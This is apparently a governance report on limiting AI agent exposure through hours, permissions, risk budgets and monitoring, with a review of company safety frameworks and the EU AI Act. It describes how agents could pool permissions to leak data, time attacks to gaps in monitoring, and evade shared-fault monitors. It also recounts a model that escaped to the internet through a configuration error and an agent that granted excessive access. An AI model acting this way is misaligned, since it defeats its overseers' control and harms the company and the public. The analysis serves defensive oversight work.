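An agent that manages accounts can also grant too much access. When asked to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account, and auto mode blocked the action. The power to grant permissions needs its own entry in the record, because an agent that has it could change all the other permissions listed there.

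When an agent delegates a task to a sub-agent, its instruction appears where a user's would normally be, so the task looks fully authorised even if no person asked for it. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the instruction when the parent agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user said.

### Pooled permissions

Suppose a company has one agent that can read customer records but can't use the internet, and another that can use the internet but can't read the records. Each looks safe by itself. If both can use the same folder, the first can save the records there and the second can send them to anyone. This could happen even if neither agent plans to steal the records, since the second might ask for sample data and the first might supply it to be helpful.

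A rule that requires two agents to agree can fail in a similar way. A company might have one agent write code and another approve it, just as many companies require a second engineer to review each change. If both agents are copies of one model, their judgements are not independent, because the reviewer may share the fault that caused the bad code.

Depending on the permission, a group of agents can have the same authority as a single member, more, or much more. If 200 agents can all read the same folder, together they can read no more than one of them could. If each can spend £50 without approval, together they can spend £10,000. If one can read secrets and another can send messages outside, the group can leak the secrets, which no member could do alone.

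A cautious company could treat all agents that can communicate with each other as a single agent with their combined permissions. It would have to include channels that nobody intended, like the one that OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used in July. This method will often overstate the danger. Two hundred office agents with one shared chat channel would count as a single agent with access to payroll, customer records and the internet, even if they only used the channel to book meeting rooms. The company could reduce the combined permissions by giving the payroll agents a separate channel, or by confirming through tests that a filter on the shared channel reliably blocks confidential data.

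## Combining capability and exposure in one threshold

A developer that has counted its agents' hours and recorded their permissions still has to decide when those figures call for stronger safeguards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, but adds that the boundary also moves with tools, permissions and operating environments. A company needs a more definite rule than that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) already has a threshold that combines heavy reliance on AI, extensive access and moderate capability, though without numbers. A rule with numbers could take at least four forms:

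- A table assigns safeguards to each combination of capability level and exposure level.
- A risk budget caps the number of severe events the developer expects in a year.
- A growth trigger demands a new assessment whenever exposure has multiplied by a set factor.
- A fixed limit caps one dangerous kind of exposure, such as the hours in which unmonitored agents can change training systems.

To compare them, suppose a developer uses the same model, of moderate ability, from May to October, so its capability score does not change. In May its agents run for 20 million agent-hours a year, equivalent to about 2,300 agents working around the clock. They can propose changes to the code that trains the next model, but a person merges each change. By October, use has risen elevenfold to 220 million hours a year, or about 25,000 agents, which is about as fast as OpenAI's use per researcher grew over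 the same months. Five hundred of the developer's agents can now change the training systems directly, and the company's monitor covers 98 per cent of their running time.

### A table of capability and exposure

The developer might publish this table:

| | Low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Monitoring of all actions |
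| Moderate capability | Standard safeguards | Monitoring of all actions | Safety case before further growth |
| High capability | Monitoring of all actions | Safety case before further growth | Approval from an outside body |

Suppose exposure is low below 10 million agent-hours a year, medium up to 100 million and high above that. Exposure also counts as high if any agent in the deployment can change training systems without approval. The developer then needs to monitor all actions in May and write a safety case by October. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

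The capability level should come from tests of the abilities relevant to the danger in question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some systems might have dangerous capabilities in certain areas despite scoring poorly on general benchmarks.

A simpler rule would classify each system by its worst score. Toh and Jain (2026) propose this in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* as a way to decide who may use a model. They rate each system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its purpose and safety record, then assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. Their autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, start sub-agents or change its own deployment. A system at level 3 or 4 moves towards the top tier even if its capability alone would put it lower.

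This prevents a good score on one scale from hiding a bad one on another. Applied to exposure, though, it would require the strictest safeguards for a weak model that sorted enormous numbers of invoices, while the table would require only monitoring for that model.

A table has abrupt cutoffs. A fleet that runs 99 million hours a year gets the same treatment as one that runs 11 million, but a fleet that runs 101 million falls in a different column. The developer also has to combine hours and permissions into a single exposure level, which hides the difference between many agents with little authority and a few with a lot.

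### A yearly risk budget

A budget avoids the edges by estimating the harm directly. It uses the formula for expected harmful events and adds the share of events that are severe. For May, the calculation is:

1. 20 million agent-hours × 1 harmful attempt per 100,000 hours = 200 attempts a year.
2. 200 attempts × 10 per cent not stopped = 20 harmful events.
3. 20 events × 1 severe event per 1,000 = 0.02 severe events a year, or one every 50 years.

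Suppose the developer will accept at most 0.02 severe events a year. In October, if the rates are unchanged, it should expect 2,200 attempts a year, leading to 220 harmful events and 0.22 severe ones, or one severe event every four and a half years. To get back to its limit, it can let only 20 of the 2,200 attempts through, so its safeguards must stop about 99.1 per cent of attempts instead of 90 per cent.

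The developer could also shrink the fleet, or train the model to make fewer attempts. If it halved the rate of attempts, safeguards that stopped 98.2 per cent of attempts would be enough. The main attraction of a budget is that the developer can choose whichever improvement costs least.

The October figures so far leave out the new permissions. The 500 agents that can change training systems run 4.4 million hours a year, 2 per cent of the total. Suppose one in 50 of their harmful events is severe, because a bad change could affect every copy of the next model. They would then cause 0.088 severe events a year, and the total would rise to 0.30. To get back to 0.02, the developer would have to cut the share of attempts that are not stopped to about 0.7 per cent. Taking direct access away from those 500 agents would remove nearly a third of the expected severe events, with little effect on how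 much work the fleet does.

Every figure here except the hours is an assumption. A company might be able to estimate the rate of attempts and the share it stops, but it can't observe how often harmful events are severe until severe events have happened.

The company must also decide which harm to count. When AI worsens an existing problem, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues generally prefer to count only the increase in risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers measure such increases against different baselines, so their results are hard to compare. This problem is smaller for misalignment, because AI that escapes its developer's control is a new danger, so the budget can include all of the risk.

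An average could also hide the worst case. Regulators in several industries set one limit for the risk to an individual and another for accidents that kill many people at once. A developer could likewise set a separate, stricter budget for events in which hundreds of agents fail together.

### A growth trigger

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used a growth trigger for training. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0*, published in 2023, committed the company to testing a model for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" and every three months. Effective compute expresses a model's improvement as the extra training compute that would have produced it. If better algorithms make a model perform as well as one trained the old way with four times the compute, its effective compute has quadrupled. The three-month rule covered gains from later fine-tuning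 and better tools.

The tests were meant to give a warning before a model reached the level that worried Anthropic. The company aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold interval, so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. If a test gave a warning and the next level of safeguards wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the factor of four but lengthened the period to six months. Anthropic used elapsed time to measure fine-tuning because it had no better measure, and warned that it might replace effective compute because the concept was fairly new. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* records a complaint that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether four times the compute or six months had passed, when it could have promised a full assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic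 employee who had worked on the policy disputed the criticism.

The example developer could use the same factor of four for exposure. Starting from 20 million agent-hours a year, it would reassess its safeguards at 80 million and again at 320 million. If growth is steady, use passes 80 million after about three months, so the developer would start one new assessment before October.

A sixfold buffer could be too small if use grows quickly. Elevenfold growth in five months is about 60 per cent a month, and Version 2.2 aimed to finish a full capability assessment within about a month. If an exposure assessment took as long and began when use had quadrupled, use would reach about 6.5 times the last assessed level before the results were in. The developer could start each assessment when use has tripled, or stop adding agents until the assessment is finished.

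Exposure has no single measure, comparable to effective compute, that combines its parts. The developer could instead reassess as soon as agent-hours, actions or the peak number of agents quadruples. Permissions would need another rule, because the number of agents that can change training systems rose from zero to 500, and a rise from zero can't be expressed as a multiple. Granting a dangerous permission for the first time should trigger an assessment by itself.

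A growth trigger takes little effort to apply and doesn't depend on an estimate of the danger, but it only requires the company to do another assessment. Three satisfactory assessments in a row would permit 64-fold growth, and there would be no upper limit on the number of agents.

### A fixed limit on the most dangerous access

A developer can also cap the kind of access it fears most. Suppose it allows 100 agent-hours a month in which agents can change training systems without monitoring. In May, no agent has such access, so the total is zero. In October, 500 agents that can change training systems run for a total of about 365,000 hours, and the monitor misses 2 per cent of that time, or 7,300 hours, which is 73 times the limit.

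At 98 per cent coverage, the developer could give this access to only six agents. To give it to all 500, the developer would need to monitor them about 99.97 per cent of the time. A more practical solution is software that removes an agent's write access whenever the monitor stops working. Agents would then have unmonitored write access only during the short delay before the software acts.

This limit requires no estimate of how often agents misbehave. A developer could calculate it from access records and monitoring logs, and an outside auditor could repeat the calculation. But it applies to only one kind of exposure, so the other 24,500 or so agents could grow in number without affecting the total. An hour also counts as monitored even if the monitor would fail to recognise an attack, so the limit works only alongside tests of the monitor.

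### What each design would miss

The example changes both hours and permissions. If they changed separately, the designs would give different results:

| Change | Table | Risk budget | Growth trigger | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours rise elevenfold, with the same permissions | Responds | Responds | Responds | No response |
| Agents gain direct access to training systems, with the same hours | Responds | Responds if the developer revises its estimate of severity | Responds if a first grant counts | Responds if monitoring has gaps |
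| The monitor misses more attempts | No response | Responds if the developer measures the change | No response | No response |
| A more capable model replaces the old one, with the same use | Responds | Responds if the developer estimates the new rates | No response | No response |

The designs work better together. A fixed limit suits access that could do irreversible damage, and a growth trigger makes sure someone reassesses a fast-growing fleet. A table is the easiest design to publish and the easiest for outsiders to check. The budget depends most on guesswork, so it is safer to use it to set the numbers in the other three than as the only rule.

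### Choosing the numbers

Koessler and colleagues similarly recommend that companies use risk limits to set capability thresholds. A company first chooses its limit, then maps how a capability could lead to harm, and sets the threshold at the capability level where it estimates that the risk would exceed the limit.

The developer could use the same steps to set a limit on exposure. With a budget of 0.02 severe events and the rates assumed for May, it can run 20 million agent-hours a year. If it improves its safeguards so that they miss 1 per cent of attempts instead of 10, it can run 200 million. If a more capable model gets past the original safeguards 30 per cent of the time, the maximum falls to 6.7 million. The boundaries between low, medium and high exposure should therefore be lower for more capable models.

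Koessler and colleagues want such calculations to inform decisions but not determine them. If a company has good reason to distrust the estimate, or if the model's benefits are substantial, it might keep a threshold that seems too lax. Crossing a risk limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. When the estimate could easily be wrong, these responses make more sense than an automatic shutdown.

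No calculation can determine how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Those industries had far more data than AI developers have, so better data alone won't produce agreement.

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, had to draw a similar line in its 2026 mathematical model of the AI labour that goes into building new AI. Cooperative labour makes the next generation easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour makes it harder. Each kind tends to reproduce itself. Cooperative systems also produce some uncooperative labour by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and developers find and repair some of the problems.

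EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share above 10 per cent as high risk. Under its central assumptions, the share starts at 5 per cent, passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years after AI begins to contribute as much to AI development as people do, and eventually settles at about 25 per cent. Halving leakage would keep the share just under 10 per cent, as would making detection and repair three to six times as effective.

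EleutherAI says it chose the 10 per cent line somewhat arbitrarily, though it thinks policy should keep the share below some limit. The forecast is also very uncertain because several important inputs rest on weak evidence. The model treats all current misbehaviour as the kind that spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI acknowledges isn't true today. It works best while uncooperative labour is rare, because it leaves out what might happen if that labour became common, such as uncooperative systems fighting the others or companies moving money from AI development to safety.

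The model is more useful for showing why a threshold on observed misbehaviour can mislead. If 10 per cent of behaviour is uncooperative, monitors that detect half of it will report 5 per cent, and monitors that detect 30 per cent of it will report 3 per cent. A company that waited for its monitors to report 10 per cent would act much too late. In EleutherAI's simulations, observed misbehaviour usually rises with the true amount, but every good outcome has a bad one that looks almost the same to the monitors. A company can count agent-hours and permissions without detecting any misbehaviour, so limits on them avoid this problem.

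### Exposure in other safety standards

Engineers in other fields have long combined the severity of a failure with exposure to it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, rates each hazard on three scales (EE World, *What are ASILs and how do they work*). Severity is how badly people could be injured. Exposure is how much of the time a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could occur. Controllability is how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury. Together, these ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D.

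ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) places this analysis in the concept phase, so engineers estimate exposure before the car is built. They don't need an exact figure because, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, the exposure classes go up in roughly tenfold steps. For example, one class covers situations that take up less than 1 per cent of operating time, and the next covers 1 to 10 per cent. AI developers could use equally broad classes, so that estimates of 150 million and 250 million running hours for a fleet would put it in the same class.

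ISO 26262 defines exposure for a single vehicle, so a hazard stays in the same class whether the manufacturer sells a thousand cars or a million. An AI developer would also have to account for how widely its system is deployed.

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems that relies on failure rates. For a safety function that operates continuously, the least strict level of IEC 61508 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and the strictest requires fewer than one per 100 million. Aviation's limit is stricter, at one per billion flight-hours.

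None of these limits caps the total number of dangerous failures. At one per 100 million hours, the example developer would expect one every five years at May's level of use and 2.2 a year at October's. A per-hour limit can be reasonable in aviation, because each passenger's risk per hour stays the same however many planes fly. But an AI that sabotaged the next model could harm people who gained nothing from the extra agent-hours, so a yearly limit on the whole fleet makes more sense for severe misalignment.

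Specialists disagree about whether exposure belongs in the rating. Van Eikema Hommes (2012) warned in *Assessment of the ISO 26262 Standard*, a review from a US Department of Transportation research centre, that estimates of exposure can be subjective, and suggested rating hazards by severity alone. Van Eikema Hommes (2016) suggested in *Assessment of Safety Standards for Automotive Electronic Control Systems* that engineers could use severity alone for software, as the aviation standard DO-178C does, and wherever they lack a statistically valid probability of failure.

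AI developers can count agent-hours, whereas car engineers have to guess how often people drive on ice. But developers cannot validly estimate the probability that a model will deliberately sabotage its successor. The argument for basing thresholds on severity alone therefore supports a fixed limit on access to training systems, however rare developers believe sabotage is.

### Systems that adapt to their safeguards

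Severity ratings, classes spaced by factors of ten and counts of operating time could all carry over from engineering to AI, but the assumption of a constant failure rate could not. A brake's chance of failure doesn't depend on whether an inspector is present, while an AI agent may behave differently when it believes nobody is watching. A strategic agent might behave well until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

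An unmonitored hour is therefore much more dangerous if the agent knows it is unmonitored. The fixed limit allowed 100 unmonitored hours a month, or 1,200 a year. At one random harmful attempt per 100,000 hours, the developer would expect one during unmonitored time about every 83 years. But an agent that could tell when the monitor was off might wait until then to make its attempt, and a single hour could be enough. The developer would need to make the gaps in monitoring unpredictable to the agent, or remove its write access during them.

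Controllability is also less stable for AI than for cars. Suppose agents make 100 harmful attempts and the monitor catches 90. The developer then trains the model against those 90, and in the next period the agents make 20 harmful attempts, of which the monitor catches 10. Ten attempts still succeed, but the share that succeeds has risen from 10 to 50 per cent, because training removed mainly the behaviour that the monitor could detect. A developer that assumed the monitor still caught 90 per cent would estimate two harmful events instead of ten.

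Engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of separate safeguards. Two monitors that each miss 10 per cent of attempts would together miss 1 per cent, nearly low enough for October's budget of 0.9 per cent. But this assumes that the monitors fail independently, and Van Eikema Hommes notes that even the parts of a car don't always do so. If both monitors are copies of the same model, they may miss the same attempts. An agent that learned what one overlooked could get past both, and together they might still miss close to 10 per cent.

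Van Eikema Hommes also stresses that a system can be unsafe even when no component has failed, because the function its designers asked for may itself be unsafe. Likewise, an AI agent can do serious damage while pursuing its assigned goal. To estimate how well safeguards work against AI, a developer should have skilled testers who know how the safeguards work try to defeat them, and repeat the test whenever the model or the monitor changes.

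### Objections and replies

Risk estimates can guide decisions even when they are very uncertain, though the uncertainty is a fair objection to basing a threshold on them. In the example, the rate of attempts could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so the true expectation in October could be anywhere from 0.022 to 2.2 severe events a year. Even the lowest figure exceeds the budget, so the developer should act regardless. And if use rises elevenfold while the rate of attempts stays the same, the share of attempts not stopped must fall to one eleventh to keep the number of events constant, whatever that rate is. The growth trigger and the fixed limit don't use the estimate.

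The more worrying problem is that a company might choose convenient estimates. If it halved its figures for the rate of attempts, the share not stopped and the share of severe events, October's 0.22 would fall to 0.028, only a little above the budget, and no single figure would look outrageous. Koessler and colleagues suggest involving outside assessors and giving each step to different people, which would make the result harder to steer. They also expect that regulators may need to make their own estimates.

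Usage also changes every day, while a model's weights stay the same between updates. A threshold that reacted to every brief rise in usage would be useless. A developer could avoid this by approving a maximum in advance and having the software that launches agents enforce it. Even elevenfold growth in five months is only about 1.6 per cent a day. At that rate, a developer that set a warning at half its limit would have about 44 days to prepare before reaching it. But permissions can change in minutes, so the developer has to check the most dangerous ones when staff grant them, not in a monthly report.

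A company could evade a limit by splitting one deployment into several. Five teams with 90 unmonitored hours each would all be under a limit of 100, although their total would be 450. To prevent this, the limit could apply to the whole company and count every copy of the model. American regulators of rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. Koessler and colleagues use this example to show that a limit must be stricter when it covers a smaller part of the risk. If a company gives each team its own limit, those limits should therefore add up to no more than the limit for the whole company.

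If the groups of agents can't communicate, a developer could reasonably count their peaks separately, but it should still add up their hours, because accidents accumulate in all of them. Adding up use across companies is much harder, because a developer might not know what permissions its customers have granted, and a customer might use models from several developers.

A plain cap on agent-hours would punish companies for careful, well-monitored use, because it would count a closely supervised hour the same as an unsupervised one. The budget avoids this by allowing more hours under better supervision, and the fixed limit avoids it by counting only unmonitored hours. A table could place a well-monitored deployment one column to the left. The developer should get this credit only if tests show that the monitor works, because a monitor that covers every action may still miss most attacks. The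 credit should also have a maximum, in case the monitor and the agents share a fault.

Finally, capability thresholds give earlier warning, which is a good reason to keep them. But a developer also knows something about exposure in advance, since it decides how many chips its agents get and which permissions to offer them. It could set limits on both before deployment, as car engineers estimate exposure before a car exists. Forecasts for outside customers would be less reliable. In the example, a capability test before May could not give warning of the growth in use and access that followed.

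## What current safety frameworks and laws ask about deployment

In the last example, a developer went from about 2,300 agents to 25,000 with the same model. As of December 2026, the frameworks of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI set no limit on such growth, and neither do the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, California and New York. Some of these rules call for a developer to consider deployment when it assesses a risk. A few require a safeguard or a report for certain kinds of use, but they almost never set a numerical threshold.

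A rule can create a duty to assess or a duty to act. A duty to assess requires the developer to study a risk, write down its conclusion or report it to someone. A duty to act requires the developer to change something, for example by adding a monitor, withdrawing access or delaying a release. The distinction matters because a developer can meet a duty to assess without changing anything.

### Google's capability levels

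Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, reached version 3.1 in April. It has two kinds of threshold. At a critical capability level, a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. At a tracked capability level, new in this version, the harm could be significant but not severe. Google then decides whether a model's risk is acceptable in four steps:

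1. In the inherent risk assessment, staff test whether the model has reached a level, leaving its safeguards out of account.
2. If it has, they develop safeguards for that level.
3. In the residual risk assessment, they estimate how much risk remains with the safeguards in place.
4. A governance body decides whether that remaining risk is acceptable.

Exposure enters the assessment at step 3, where assessors may consider "the scope of the deployment", because small private deployments may pose much less risk than large public ones. A model below every level does not reach step 3. The framework treats its risk as acceptable for further development and deployment, since the model should lack the abilities needed for serious harm.

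A model reaches the lowest level for misalignment when it is so aware of its situation and so able to evade basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then assess the misalignment risk periodically, including from "high-risk internal deployments". These are uses by its own staff, such as building the company's security infrastructure or automating AI research, that could enable a severe threat. If Google finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

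This category is the closest the framework comes to an exposure trigger, though it depends on the model's purpose rather than how much Google uses it. In the example, even a single agent that can change training systems would probably qualify. Once Google had approved the use of such agents, an increase from 500 to 5,000 would not require a new approval, although it might factor into the next periodic assessment.

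Google gives the same guidance on deployment scope for misuse and misalignment, but the guidance suits misuse better, because even a small internal deployment may give a misaligned model access to training systems.

The timing of Google's full capability assessment is also tied to external deployment. The assessment takes place before a model is first deployed externally, so staff could already have been using the model internally for some time. Google reduces this gap with lighter tests after each round of later training and alert thresholds set slightly below the critical levels. A new version needs another full assessment if its abilities have materially increased. The framework has no matching rule for a material increase in use, though Google may revise its assessments after an incident or because of what it learns from monitoring.

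One of Google's thresholds depends on use. A model reaches the first critical level for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result, so an unused model could not reach it, however capable. A model reaches the second level if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost, even if Google has not yet handed over any of that work. Google recommends stronger security for the model's weights at both levels, but neither level limits the number of agents.

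### Anthropic's usage threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes further. Version 3.4, in force since July, lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The misalignment threshold covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and also have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The combination must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe.

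Under this definition, the same model could be below the threshold when ten engineers use it and above it when thousands of agents run unattended. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside large AI companies, where agents could interfere with their successors' training or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. The threshold might later apply to AI used in government.

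The policy doesn't specify how much reliance counts as high or how much access counts as extensive. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is more precise. A model could meet it by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company could also meet it by doubling the pace of progress. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one and produce an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

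When a model crosses the misalignment threshold, Anthropic mostly has to assess the risk. It plans to publish an account of its systems' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors them, and how much risk remains. In a separate column, it recommends that every developer in the industry "make a strong argument" that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. While the risk is only plausible, the argument could be simple and rest mainly on what the model can't do. Later it might have to include code review, monitoring, limits on what agents can access, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive.

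Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it. The company argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real problem for any company acting alone, but as a result, the most exposure-sensitive threshold in a major framework does not firmly commit the company to holding anything back.

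The policy's promises to delay depend on the automated-research threshold and on competitors. Anthropic would delay development and deployment as needed if it had a model that met the threshold, had clear evidence that no rival would soon have one, and lacked a strong argument that it had contained the risk. It would also delay if all rivals with such models had strong safety measures and its own fell short. Wide access and heavy reliance alone would not oblige it to wait, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, so any duty to delay now depends on what its rivals have built and how strong their safety measures are.

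Internal use can trigger a duty to report. Anthropic's periodic risk reports must cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", again without a numerical threshold. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly more misalignment or automated-research risk than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. That period starts when the company makes the determination, and the model could already have been in use for weeks by then.

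The July revision also made the automated-research threshold less sensitive to how much work is delegated to AI. If AI tools dramatically sped up progress but other factors slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even if agents were doing most of the work. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been hard to define and that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible. One such threshold could be based on the share of compute that AI directs.

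### Anthropic's roadmap

Alongside the policy, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and public policy. The goals are public but "not hard commitments", and the company reports whether it has met them. It says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it has failed to reach it.

The goal in Anthropic's policy most relevant to exposure is to have "eyes on everything" in internal AI development. Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from Anthropic's published principles. The same logs could show how many hours agents run and which systems they change, but none of the policy's goals would limit either.

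*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, praises the roadmap and risk reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argues that an honest account of what a company can promise is better than commitments the company won't keep. It also warns that other developers could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

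### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm worse and needs safeguards before deployment. If a model could open up new routes, its capability is "Critical" and it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, as a research category but has set no threshold for it.

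OpenAI's framework ties a requirement to scale in one place: a model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI could use the same model on a small scale without those safeguards, so scale is part of the trigger, unlike in Google's guidance on scope. The framework doesn't define "large-scale". Twenty-five thousand agents would surely qualify, but a team of fifty engineers with four agents each might not.

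*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, calls this attention to internal deployment a great improvement on the previous version, which had a single sentence on alignment. But it objects that only the cyber category triggers such safeguards. A model that was very good at AI research but mediocre at hacking could run at any scale without triggering the misalignment clause. The commentary adds that the framework generally doesn't specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, and so commits OpenAI to little.

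A significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model can also lead to a new assessment. The framework's examples are letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights and adding major features. They don't include running ten times as many copies, though OpenAI could decide that such an increase made an earlier safeguards report out of date.

The misalignment clause caused a dispute in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI replied in the model's system card that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combine High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which it judged this model lacked. The framework has no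 threshold for autonomy, so outsiders had no published standard for checking that judgement.

### The rewrite announced in August

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training After Hugging Face* reports that it did so because models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, and that much of the document dates to 2023. OpenAI still used the April 2025 version when it rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, which leaves the old one in force.

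In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). It does not replace the company's Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of its approach. According to the new document, the two overlap, but the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the compute thresholds in the law.

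Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI now requires enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. OpenAI designed the monitoring system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. This requirement depends on access as well as capability, unlike most of the framework's own thresholds.

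OpenAI's latest proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, again focuses on capability. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They suggest perplexity as a measure, as Pachocki does, along with how easily people can monitor a model, but neither measures deployment.

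### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's policy statement of 18 November, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gives access a larger role. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are sufficient for "the model's capabilities and access".

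In the research stage, OpenAI doesn't yet know how far it can trust a model, so it relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Models are trained without live internet access. Sandboxes and virtual machines isolate the work, and a further barrier cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break out or contact agents they should be isolated from.

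Models have wider access in internal deployment, so OpenAI relies more there on the model's alignment, controls in the surrounding system and live monitoring. IT之家 reports that the company watches especially for attempts to get round security restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised destinations. OpenAI says it monitors all internal deployments that use tools, and most other settings where it deploys frontier models.

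OpenAI has also responded to a containment failure without waiting for a new capability score. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a "Control Room", which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order.

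The protection that 35 seconds gives depends on exposure. If agents each take 45 actions an hour, the rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's agents, ten of them would take about four actions in that time, and 25,000 would take about 11,000.

The statement gives more weight to access than the framework does, but it leaves two gaps. A review between stages does not by itself catch growth within a stage. Staff could increase the number of agents from 100 to 10,000, or give them a new permission, while the model remained in internal deployment. OpenAI also gives no figure for how much access is too much at a given level of ability, so outsiders can't tell when its protections would count as insufficient.

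### Reach in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Most frontier models qualify because of the computing power used to train them, but the European Commission can also designate a model based on the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a numerical threshold for deployment.

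The annex covers a model's size, training data, training compute, and types of input and output. It also has three criteria that concern deployment at least in part:

- The Commission considers tests of the model's abilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".
- It considers the model's reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model.
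- It considers the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

Once a model passes 10,000 business users, the Act presumes that it meets one criterion for systemic risk, but the Commission must still decide whether to place it in the systemic-risk class. The criteria would make the most difference for a widely used model that took too little compute to train for the Act to presume systemic risk.

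The figure is also a poor measure of exposure to misalignment. A firm that uses one chatbot counts as much as a firm that runs 50,000 agents. A developer that runs 25,000 agents for its own research and has no customers would have no business users.

More generally, it is unclear how the Act applies to internal use. The recitals, which help courts interpret the law, suggest that the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Agents that write code for next year's commercial model seem essential to a product, but a company could argue otherwise.

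### Trigger points in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter lists sources of systemic risk that signatories should consider. Many are measures of exposure: the model's access to tools and computing power, how easily it can run in parallel, the level of human oversight, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems.

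The code's requirements for thresholds are looser. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capability, and may add the model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A company could therefore comply whether or not its tiers account for exposure.

Between full assessments, signatories must run lighter tests at trigger points they choose. Under the code, these points could be based on, for example, elapsed time, training compute, user access, inference compute (the computing used to run a model) or affordances. A developer could promise new tests whenever its inference compute quadruples, which would be a growth trigger, or it could test at fixed intervals regardless of growth.

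The code also allows a signatory to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the signatory judges the systemic risks acceptable. If a material change in the model's use or tools undermines an earlier judgement, the signatory must update its report to the EU's AI Office. The company still decides what is acceptable, and the code does not define how many more agents amount to a material change.

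### California and New York

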